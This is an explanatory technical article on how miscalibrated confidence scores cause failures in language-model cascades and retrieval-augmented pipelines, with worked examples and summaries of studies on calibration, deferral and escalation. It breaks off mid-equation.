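# How miscalibrated confidence signals cause failures in model cascades and retrieval pipelines

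## What a confidence gate is and what it needs from its score

Many AI systems answer questions in stages. A cheap language model tries first, and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap one seems unsure. Or a model answers from what it learned in training, and a search step supplies documents if that knowledge seems insufficient. Whether the next stage runs usually depends on a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to an answer or a passage as a sign of how likely it is to be right. A gate is a rule that compares this score with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and chooses the next step: keep the answer, escalate the question, retrieve evidence, discard a passage, or abstain (give no answer).

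Gates exist to save time and money, since easy questions don't need the expensive stage. But a misleading score in a gate changes which model answers, what input that model receives, and whether anything checks the result, in addition to misinforming anyone who reads it.

### One question through two systems

Take a question from OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for software developers: "When did we go to the moon?"

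A cascade arranges models in order of cost, cheapest first. Suppose the small model answers "1969" with a confidence score of 0.92 and the threshold is 0.8. The gate keeps the answer, and the large model never runs. If the score were 0.55, the system would pass the question to the stronger fallback model. This is called escalation, though many papers call it deferral. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for any number of models: run the current model, stop if its confidence exceeds its threshold, and otherwise move to the next. The last model has no gate, so the system keeps its answer whatever the score.

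Suppose the small model had instead answered "1972", also with a score of 0.92. The gate would have kept that wrong answer too. Confident errors like this limit the whole cascade's accuracy, because a fallback can't correct answers to questions it never receives.

The other system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in a model's prompt before the model answers. This system can apply four gates to the moon question.

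1. **Whether to search.** In the pipeline that *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) describes, the model first writes a provisional answer and a confidence estimate. Above the threshold, the system returns that answer. Below it, the system fetches five passages and makes a separate call for the final answer.
2. **Which passages to keep.** The retriever is the component that finds candidate passages. In the standard set-up, as *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) lays it out, the system splits documents into chunks, turns each chunk and the question into a list of numbers (an embedding), and picks the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to the question's. In OpenAI's example, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one about Neil Armstrong 43%, and one about a delicious moon cake 28%. OpenAI's service has a setting called `score_threshold` that drops low-scoring passages. At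 0.4 the moon cake goes; at 0.5 Armstrong goes with it.
3. **Which passages survive a second look.** A reranker is a slower model that takes question and passage together and re-scores them for relevance. Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank* suggests finding a cut-off by scoring 30 to 50 typical queries, each with a document of borderline relevance, and using the average as a guide.
4. **What to do with the new answer.** The model answers again with the passages in view, and its answer gets a fresh score. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested a controller that returns the answer at 0.7 or above and otherwise retrieves more, up to three times. Once that budget is gone, it abstains at 0.3 or below and escalates anything in between.

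So a retrieval pipeline can end in a cascade, and a score from one stage can set the conditions for the next.

### What the scores measure

None of these numbers measures truth directly.

**Token probabilities** come from the model itself, which writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just because it is long. The result measures how expected the wording is given the preceding text. "1969" and "It was in 1969" can score very differently even when they mean the same thing. The score also depends heavily on the preceding text. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only what came before it. The average score was 0.149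 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

**Verbalized confidence** is a confidence level the model states when asked. It is popular in systems built on commercial models because it needs no access to the model's internals. It measures the number the model tends to produce in that context, which tends to be high and round, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and asked only for a probability, the stated probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

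**Sample agreement** is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If a model answers 1969 in eight of ten runs, the score is 0.8. Better versions group answers by meaning before counting. This example requires ten runs for a single question. The score measures only how consistently the model gives one answer, so a model that has learned the wrong date can repeat it in every run and score 1.0.

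**Retriever and reranker scores** describe passages rather than answers. A retriever score measures how close two embeddings are, so the moon cake's 28% does not mean a 28% chance that the passage contains the date. A reranker score is a model's estimate of relevance. Cohere scales its reranker score from 0 to 1 but intends it for ranking, and warns that its level depends on the query and that a document scoring 0.91 is not necessarily twice as relevant as one scoring 0.04.

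### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A small invented example is enough to define the measures researchers use. A model answers ten questions, and its scores take only two values.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

**Calibration** means that the score matches how often the model is right. Of all answers scored 0.9, 90% should be right. In this example, 80% of them are right, and 40% of those scored 0.6, so the model is overconfident at both levels.

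**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures this as a single number. To compute it, we group the answers by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. That gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Real scores take many values, so someone has to choose the groups, and Lin and colleagues point out that this choice can change which of two methods looks better.

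**Discrimination** is a score's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, **AUROC**, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

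**Coverage** is the share of questions that the system answers without escalating or abstaining. It should be read alongside the **error rate among kept answers**. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the top five of the ten answers, which gives 50% coverage and a 20% error rate. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all ten, which raises coverage to 100% and the error rate to 40%. Six of the ten answers are right, so a perfect ranking would have allowed 60% coverage with no errors.

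A score can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers at all. If a model attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of right and wrong answers is tied. The score is useless for gating because any threshold up to 0.8 keeps every answer, including the errors, and any higher threshold keeps none. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A score can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If the six right answers above all scored 0.4 and the four wrong ones 0.3, the ECE would be 0.48, but a threshold of 0.35 would separate right from wrong without error.

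Confidence scores with typical AUROC values can force a gate to discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUROC values were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, a gate has to discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, follows a convention that calls an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable" and 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent", but "acceptable" overstates how well a score in that range works in a gate.

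### What recalibration can repair

The standard remedy for a miscalibrated score is to recalibrate it by fitting a function from the score to the observed accuracy on answers whose correctness is known, then using the function's output instead. In the ten-answer example, this turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4, which reduces the ECE from 0.15 to zero.

Applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores doesn't change the AUROC, because every pair of answers keeps its order. A score s reaches a threshold t exactly when f(s) reaches f(t), so a gate could already keep any set of answers it can keep with the new scores by using a different threshold on the old ones. The wrong answer that scored 0.9 now scores 0.8, and so do the four right answers that had the same score. No function of the score alone can separate them, because equal inputs give equal outputs.

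Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that recalibration cannot improve a model's ranking of its answers if it preserves their order. They also note that some methods don't fully preserve it. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, can reorder a few answers and so help a little. Histogram binning, which gives every score in a range the same new value, creates ties and can do harm. In their image-classification experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which does reorder them, reduced that distance most.

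Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether recalibration matters in practice. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, recalibrated the score that decided whether to retrieve and chose a new threshold on development questions. No decision changed in any of the 50 combinations they checked. Chhikara instead kept the threshold at 0.7 and replaced raw confidence with recalibrated confidence, replaying the same stored answers both times. With the model Mistral Small 4, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset that require combining several facts, coverage fell from 100% to 55.7% and accuracy among kept answers rose from 42.1% to 83.1%. On the harder MuSiQue dataset, coverage fell from 99.7% to 7.3% and accuracy among kept answers rose from 15.9% to 45.5%. But the share of all questions that the system answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%, and the average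 number of retrievals rose from 0.26 to 2.92.

The results are consistent because the studies handled the threshold differently. Dong and colleagues let it move with the scale, so recalibration had no effect. Chhikara kept it fixed, so recalibration made the gate safer but also made it answer much less often. Chhikara gave no credit for abstentions or escalations, which makes the MuSiQue figure look worse than it would with a good fallback model behind the gate. Even after recalibration, a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of being correct on MuSiQue, where fewer than half of the kept answers were right. Chhikara had fitted the recalibration function on both datasets together, using answers given before any retrieval.

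### Three faults

A gate can fail because its score ranks questions badly, has a shifted scale, or doesn't account for what the next stage will do. All three failures look alike because they let the wrong questions pass, but they need different repairs.

When a confidence score ranks answers badly, wrong answers score as high as right ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of failure for another, and recalibration doesn't change the ranking. The system needs a different score that contains information the old one lacks.

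When the score scale shifts, the ranking may still be correct, but the scores have moved relative to a fixed threshold. This is the fault that recalibration or a new threshold can repair, and it can occur without any change to the gate. Pinecone, which hosts search databases, told customers on its documentation page for *cohere-rerank-3.5* that from August 1, 2026 a successor model would automatically serve requests for that reranker and would return different relevance scores. Sorting by score still works after such a switch, as Pinecone explains in its reranking guide, but any fixed threshold needs recalibrating.

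Even a score with good calibration and good ranking can have the remaining fault, which is that it estimates the chance that the current answer is right, while the decision to escalate depends on how much the next stage would improve that answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the optimal rule for a two-model cascade, which is to escalate when the fallback model's chance of being right, minus the small model's chance, exceeds the cost of running the fallback. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of being right on one question and the fallback has 45%, while on a second question the chances are 60% and 95%. A gate on the small model's confidence escalates the first question before the second and gains 5 percentage points, when escalating the second would have gained 35. This gate is still optimal if the fallback is equally likely to be right on every question, because the difference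 then depends only on the small model. It can do badly when the fallback is a specialist that is strong on some questions and weak on the rest. Researchers can test for this by checking whether low-confidence questions are the ones escalation would fix, not just the ones the small model gets wrong. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), scores identified the fixable questions best on MMLU and TriviaQA and came closer to guessing on the other datasets.

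Retrieval has the same problem, and the retrieved passages can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Dong and colleagues measured these changes on trivia questions. When Qwen3-8B read five passages from a small pool prepared for each question, 33.7% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. When the larger Qwen3-32B read five passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, 9.2% changed from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. The value of searching depends on the retriever and the collection, but a confidence score that the model produces before it searches doesn't account for either.

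These two rates also limit what any gate can achieve. A perfect gate would be right whenever either answer, with or without passages, was right. It would beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by the smaller of the two rates, which was 3.7 points in the prepared pools and 9.2 for the larger model on Wikipedia. Confidence before the search partly predicted whether the first passage would rescue or harm the answer, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 across seven settings. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, which is close to chance. Retriever scores don't necessarily predict the value of a search either. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that the system's similarity score could not identify the questions where retrieval would help the answer. Chhikara recommends using calibrated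 confidence to decide whether an answer is safe to return, and estimating the value of another search separately.

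## A grading cascade whose small model is almost always confident

A system for grading school mathematics shows what happens to a gate when the confidence score hardly varies. Tyler Burleigh of the education nonprofit Khan Academy built three cascades for *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, published in April 2026, each pairing a small model with a large one from the same company. All three had the same task, prompt and rule for choosing a threshold, but they differed in how well the small model's stated confidence separated its right judgments from its wrong ones.

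### Grading students' explanations

Some Khan Academy test items ask a student to solve a problem and then explain the reasoning to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions for up to four turns. A grader reads the conversation and decides whether the student has met a criterion. Burleigh used 1,200 of these conversations, covering four high-school items and seven criteria, which gave 2,100 decisions. Three experts made each decision independently, and the majority verdict counted as correct. They were unanimous 90% of the time.

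Students met the criterion in only 25% of the decisions, so a grader that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time. Burleigh therefore reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The small model wrote a short justification, then its verdict, then a number from 0 to 100 in reply to the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" Both models in each pair graded all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could replay the cascade at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 without calling the models again. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, or the one with the highest kappa if none did.

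| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's kappa | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Large model's kappa | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Cascade's kappa | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
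| Saving over large model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Claude cascade agreed with the experts about as well as Opus did, at 76% lower cost, and it cut the median response time from 5.3 seconds to 2.1. The difference in kappa was −0.017 (95% confidence interval −0.039 to +0.005), which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are equal, because the interval includes losses of up to 0.039, more than the 0.036 gap between Haiku alone and Opus.

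The GPT cascade was also statistically indistinguishable from its large model, but it escalated nearly half of the decisions. GPT-5.4 nano's stated confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy warranted, and each unnecessary escalation cost money.

Gemini Lite, by contrast, was almost always highly confident. It was right 89.5% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 99.4% on decisions where the experts were unanimous and 98.0% where they split. About 87% of its decisions had the same, highest confidence score. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the cascade fell 0.026 short of Gemini Pro, and this time the interval (−0.042 to −0.010) excluded zero.

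The gate still caught some errors. Gemini Lite's kappa was 0.250 on the 263 decisions the gate escalated, compared with 0.828 on the ones it kept. The cascade closed 0.043 of the 0.070 gap between the two Gemini models, a larger share than the Claude cascade closed of its own gap. At the study's prices, it cost about $1.09 per 1,000 decisions and matched the kappa of Claude Haiku alone, which cost $1.64. The cascade could not improve further because most of the remaining errors were among the 1,837 decisions with top confidence, where the score could not separate errors from correct decisions.

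Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same decisions used to measure the results, which can make a cascade look better than it is. Average kappa barely changed under five-fold cross-validation, where Burleigh chose the thresholds on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, so overfitting is probably not a serious problem within this dataset. But every fold drew on the same four items, so the test doesn't show whether the thresholds would work on a new item, which a teacher would want to know.

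### The errors a fallback never sees

Some algebra shows how much damage the kept errors do. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, describes a two-model cascade with five quantities:

- q is the share of questions that the small model answers correctly.
- s is the share of its wrong answers that the gate escalates.
- f is the share of its right answers that the gate escalates.
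- u is the fallback model's error rate.
- e is the share of all questions that the gate escalates.

Every question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the small model is right and whether the gate escalates. Take a small model with q = 0.80, a gate with s = 0.60 and f = 0.10, and a fallback with u = 0.08. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Small model | Gate | Share of questions | Questions | Final errors |
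|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps | q(1 − f) | 720 | 0 |
| Right | Escalates | qf | 80 | 6.4 |
| Wrong | Keeps | (1 − q)(1 − s) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Escalates | (1 − q)s | 120 | 9.6 |

The two "escalates" rows add up to the escalation rate:

e = s(1 − q) + fq = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

The fallback gets a share u of those questions wrong, and the kept errors stay wrong. The cascade's total error is therefore

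(1 − q)(1 − s) + ue = 0.08 + 0.016 = 0.096

The cascade is wrong on 9.6% of questions, and 8 of those 9.6 points come from questions that the fallback never received. A perfect fallback would remove only the other 1.6 points, raising accuracy to 92%. That ceiling is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s), which doesn't depend on the fallback's accuracy, u. A modestly better gate would help more. Raising s from 0.60 to 0.70, with f and the fallback unchanged, would reduce the total error to about 7.8%.

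The formula holds u constant regardless of which questions the gate escalates. This is optimistic, because Gemini Pro's kappa was 0.810 overall but 0.513 on the decisions Gemini Lite escalated. The first term doesn't depend on this assumption.

The published figures allow an estimate of s for Gemini Lite. A score with only two levels has an AUROC of (1 + s − f)/2. If Gemini Lite's three values are treated as two levels (the top one and everything below it), an AUROC of 0.678 and an escalation rate of 12.5% give an s of roughly 0.44 and an f of roughly 0.09. By this estimate, Gemini Lite stated its highest confidence on more than half of its errors. These errors make up about 6% of all decisions, and improving Gemini Pro could not have corrected them.

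### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold lifts the ceiling because it increases s, but it also increases f, and the right answers usually outnumber the wrong ones.

Ahuja uses a cost ratio κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa), which is the cost of running the small model once divided by the cost of one escalation. The small model runs on every question and a share e also goes to the fallback, so the cascade costs κ + e times as much as sending everything to the fallback. The saving is therefore 1 − κ − e, which is positive only if e < 1 − κ. In the grading study, κ was about 0.17 for the Claude pair, 0.04 for GPT and 0.07 for Gemini. Combining these values with each cascade's escalation rate reproduces the savings of 76%, 49% and 81%.

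Suppose the cascade in the worked example has the Claude pair's κ of 0.17. At the original threshold, the ceiling is 92% and the saving is 63%. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of the errors along with 30% of the right answers. The ceiling rises to 96%, but the gate escalates 40% of questions and the saving drops to 43%. Catching 95% of the errors might mean escalating 60% of the right answers too, which would give a ceiling of 99% and a saving of 16%. If the gate escalated more than 83% of questions, dropping the small model would be cheaper.

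Ahuja turns this trade-off into a test of whether any threshold is worth using. An operator first chooses δ, the most extra error to tolerate over the fallback's own error rate. The quality of the confidence score then determines e_q, the lowest escalation rate that keeps the extra error within δ. A worthwhile threshold exists only if κ < 1 − e_q.

In the worked example, a tolerance of 2 points limits total error to 10%. With a perfect score, the cascade could meet that limit by escalating about 11% of questions, all of which the small model got wrong. With the gate described above, it has to escalate 20%. With a score that carried no information, it would be choosing questions at random and would have to escalate 83%, which at a κ of 0.17 costs slightly more than using the fallback for everything. Ahuja derives this result but doesn't test it on a running system. The result also depends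 heavily on κ, which can be close to zero if the small model runs on hardware the operator already owns. Even a useless score then permits some saving, though 83% of questions would still go to the fallback.

With Gemini Lite the operator can't even make the trade gradually, because 87% of the decisions had the same score and a threshold can't separate them. The gate keeps all of them at 0.99 and escalates all of them once the threshold is just above the top score, at which point the cascade costs 7% more than Gemini Pro alone. The system could escalate a random part of the tied group, but only about one in fifteen of those decisions was wrong, so most of the escalations would go to decisions that were already correct.

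### How a wrong answer gets a high score

Other small models have the same problem as Gemini Lite. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer two multiple-choice tests and state their confidence in each answer. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, while stated confidence hardly changed. AUROC never exceeded 0.66, and Gemma 3 12B, which got 89% of the science questions right, had an AUROC of 0.51.

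Token probabilities can be just as misleading in small reasoning models, which write out a solution step by step before answering. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 160 solutions to ten problems on which small models did much worse than large ones. They called a step overconfident if the model had given more than 85% of its tokens a probability above about 95%. Clearly wrong steps appeared in 93 solutions, and 88 of those also contained an overconfident step. Across all 160 solutions, 38.1% of steps were overconfident.

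The 94.6% figure (88 of 93) is a share of solutions and the 38.1% figure is a share of steps, so they aren't directly comparable. If overconfident steps were distributed at random, a solution with only six steps would contain at least one 94% of the time. The counts therefore don't show that wrong steps receive higher confidence than right ones.

In one example, a model had to convert 2 hours and 24 minutes into minutes. It wrote "144 + 24 = 168", adding the 24 minutes a second time, and 96% of the tokens in that step passed the probability cut-off. Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, and 168 is the correct continuation of "144 + 24 =". The mistake takes up only a token or two, and the rest of the step follows naturally from it.

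Zhao and colleagues built a system that reverses the usual gate, so that the large model rewrites a step when the small one is too confident. When they defined overconfidence more strictly on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of steps that met the definition fell from 26% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 29.6% to 26.3%. That fits their explanation, but having a stronger model rewrite more steps would probably improve accuracy regardless of which steps it rewrote. They say the relationship between overconfidence and actual errors is poorly understood.

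An older source of confident errors is how the score is calculated. Early language-model cascades borrowed a rule from image classifiers, which escalate when the probability of the predicted label is low. For text, the natural equivalent is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities (or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms). Extra tokens can lower this product but never raise it, so a cascade can accept a short wrong answer and escalate a long correct one. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.90 each give 0.59, while twenty tokens at 0.95 give 0.36, even though the model was more confident in each token of the longer answer.

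Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, measured this length bias with Google's FLAN-T5 models. On trivia questions, the summed score produced a worse trade-off between quality and escalation than escalating questions at random. Averaging over length, as Kim and Kang's geometric mean does, overcorrected in translation and escalated too many short outputs. An average can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one token, a year, has 0.20, the geometric mean is still 0.91.

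Length wasn't pure noise, though. The longest translations often consisted of one phrase repeated over and over, and those were good candidates for escalation.

### Changing the score

Recalibration can't break ties between scores, and some methods create new ones. Shen found that isotonic regression, which maps scores to accuracy using a step function that never decreases, reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and left only one in the worst cases. This made a usable score similar to Gemini Lite's.

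Gupta and colleagues built a new score that keeps more of the information in the token probabilities. A small neural network takes several quantiles of the probabilities in an answer (the lowest, the middle and so on), along with their sum and average. For questions with a right or wrong answer, the network learns to predict whether the small model is wrong *and* the large one right, which is much closer to the gain from escalating than plain confidence is. They scored each rule by the average quality of the cascade over all escalation rates. On the trivia questions, the learned rule beat random escalation by 15%, while the plain average beat it by 4% and the sum did 13% worse than random. On Swahili questions, the sum did slightly better than the learned rule.

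This rule needs token probabilities and labelled questions that both models have answered. Burleigh used stated confidence instead, partly because Anthropic doesn't provide token probabilities and OpenAI withholds them when GPT-5.4 is reasoning.

Sampling several answers avoids that problem but raises κ. At the grading study's prices, six calls to Haiku cost more than one call to Opus. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) accept the extra cost in return for a guarantee. They sample 16 answers to each multiple-choice question and discard any option whose share of the answers falls below a cut-off. The system returns the remaining option if there is exactly one, and otherwise escalates. They use labelled questions to set the cut-off low enough that the correct option survives on at least a chosen fraction of them, such as 95%. At that setting, a two-model cascade has at most a 10%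 probability of returning a sole surviving option that is wrong, provided that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

This method works for choosing a threshold, and it beat the best tuned alternative in most of the comparisons Dou and colleagues ran. It doesn't reveal confident errors, because a model that repeats one wrong answer 16 times still leaves a single option. The guarantee holds because of the cut-off, which has to fall to zero if more than 5% of the labelled questions never get a correct answer from the small model. Every option then survives, and the system escalates every question. Shen's method is similarly strict, approving a threshold only if 200 labelled questions support it statistically. It approved a threshold for 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test when the permitted error rate was 20%, and for none when it was 10%.

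The most direct repair is to train the small model to be less sure when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, call their version Gatekeeper. After ordinary training, the small model goes through a further round with a two-part objective:

loss = α × (loss on correct predictions) + (1 − α) × (loss on incorrect predictions)

The first part raises the probability of a correct prediction, while the second responds to an incorrect one by evening out the model's probabilities across all options, so no option has a high score. For text, the method does this for each token. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts.

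They measured the result with a deferral score, where 0 means the gate does no better than random escalation and 1 means it escalates all of the small model's errors before anything else. With Google's Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the fallback, they report that the score rose sevenfold on the easy part of a science test and tenfold on the hard part. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untrained gate must have been close to random. Instructing the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, didn't reliably help.

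A low α gives the best separation between right and wrong answers, but it makes the small model less accurate because the training no longer rewards learning the hard cases. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) trained Gatekeeper cascades to sort small images into ten categories and kept the threshold at 0.7. With α at 0.1, the deferral score was 0.861, the best they measured on that task, but the cascade got only 58.4% of the images right, fewer than the untuned small model did alone. With α at 0.9, the cascade got 92.2% right, but its deferral score of 0.686 was barely above the 0.674 it had without any Gatekeeper training. Some of the lost accuracy at low α may come from a shift in the scale of the confidence scores, which a different threshold could correct.

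Training also used only clean images. When Mitra and colleagues added visual noise, the deferral score fell to about 0.35, although the large model still got 84% of the images right at the mildest noise level. On image sequences that degraded frame by frame, the gate escalated fewer images even though the small model made more mistakes. The escalated share fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%.

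## Eight models in a cascade: when a good confidence score adds little accuracy

The Gemini grading cascade fell short because the small model's confidence predicted its errors poorly. A confidence score that predicts errors better doesn't guarantee a better cascade, because the fallback often gets the same questions wrong. Escalating those questions costs money without improving the result.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

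In symbols, the optimal rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived is to escalate if

p₂ − p₁ > c

where p₁ and p₂ are the first model's and the fallback's chances of being right on the question, and c is the cost of running the fallback.

When a gate departs from this rule, it loses the difference between p₂ − p₁ and c. The loss is therefore small near the boundary and large on questions where the two models differ widely.

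A confidence gate uses only an estimate of p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that even a perfect estimate of p₁ is enough only in some cases. It gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and escalation if sorting the questions by p₁ puts them in the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. This holds not only for a fallback with the same accuracy on every question but also for one that gets worse on harder questions, as long as its accuracy drops more slowly than the first model's. This invented example compares a steady fallback with one that fails on hard questions:

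| Question | First model | Steady fallback | Benefit | Failing fallback | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the steady fallback, the question with the lowest confidence also benefits most from escalation. With the failing fallback, a confidence gate still escalates the hard question first and gains 10 percentage points, but escalating the medium question would have gained 30.

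Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the order breaks down, and they reproduced each with image classifiers.

The first is a specialist fallback, which paired a small network trained on all the categories in the ImageNet photo collection with a larger one trained on every dog photo but only 4% or 2% of the others. The confidence gate sent non-dog photos to the dog specialist. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence did much better, but it isn't practical because it has to run the specialist on every photo. When the larger network was trained on all the photos, the two rules performed about equally.

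Noisy labels cause a different problem. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Both networks were close to guessing on those categories, so the small network's confidence was low and the gate used its escalations on images where the large network was no better.

The third situation is distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Some categories had 50 training images instead of 500, but all categories were equally common in the test. The larger network handled the scarce categories better, so most of the benefit of using it came from them, and the small network's confidence predicted that benefit poorly.

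### What a second model adds, and a third

Dylan Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* reports a much larger test with language models. It used eight models, ranging in price from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), TriviaQA, MATH (competition problems), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). It also used nine confidence scores. Five came directly from token probabilities, two from predictors trained to estimate whether the current model was right, and two from predictors trained to estimate how much the next model would improve the answer.

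For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched all sequences of up to five models, ordered by cost, along with their thresholds. Bouchard chose the cascade that was most accurate on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 50 random splits.

Cascades of at most two models beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further average gain in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain in the other 17 was 0.43 points.

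Overfitting explains part of this. A longer cascade has more thresholds to fit, so it can look better on the questions used to choose it and do worse on new ones. But when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, which removes that penalty, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. The models' prices don't explain it, since a third model slightly reduced accuracy on four benchmarks under all nine alternative price spacings and helped only on TriviaQA. Few questions reached a third model, between 0.07% and 7.5% with one typical score.

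Some of the gain from adding a second model may also come from higher spending. A single model often costs well under the budget, and a cascade can use the remainder to send some queries to a better model. With the same typical score, two-model cascades spent more than single models by an average of 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Comparing the gate with random escalation at the same rate is a better test of what the confidence score contributes.

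The next table gives Bouchard's results for a score that combines the five token-probability measures to predict whether the current model's answer is correct. The first two columns show how well the score predicts this for each model. The gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | AUROC for first model | AUROC for fallback | Gain over random escalation | Gain over best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
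| MMLU | 0.80 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| MATH | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| SimpleQA | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

On SimpleQA the score is fairly good at finding the first model's errors, and the cascade beats the best single model by more than on any other benchmark. Yet using the score to choose which questions to escalate gains only 0.6 points over choosing them at random. Another score, based on the least certain token in the answer, had an AUROC of 0.73 and gained 0.08 points. The last two columns average over escalation rates and budgets respectively, so the difference between them wouldn't mean much. Still, most of the advantage on SimpleQA probably came from dividing the questions between two models, which can also be done at random.

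### Why a score can predict errors and still not help

Bouchard derived an identity that accounts for these differences. For a two-model cascade, let a₁ be the first model's accuracy and a₂ the fallback's. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's score predicts its own correctness, and AUROC₂ how well the same score predicts the fallback's. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

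a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

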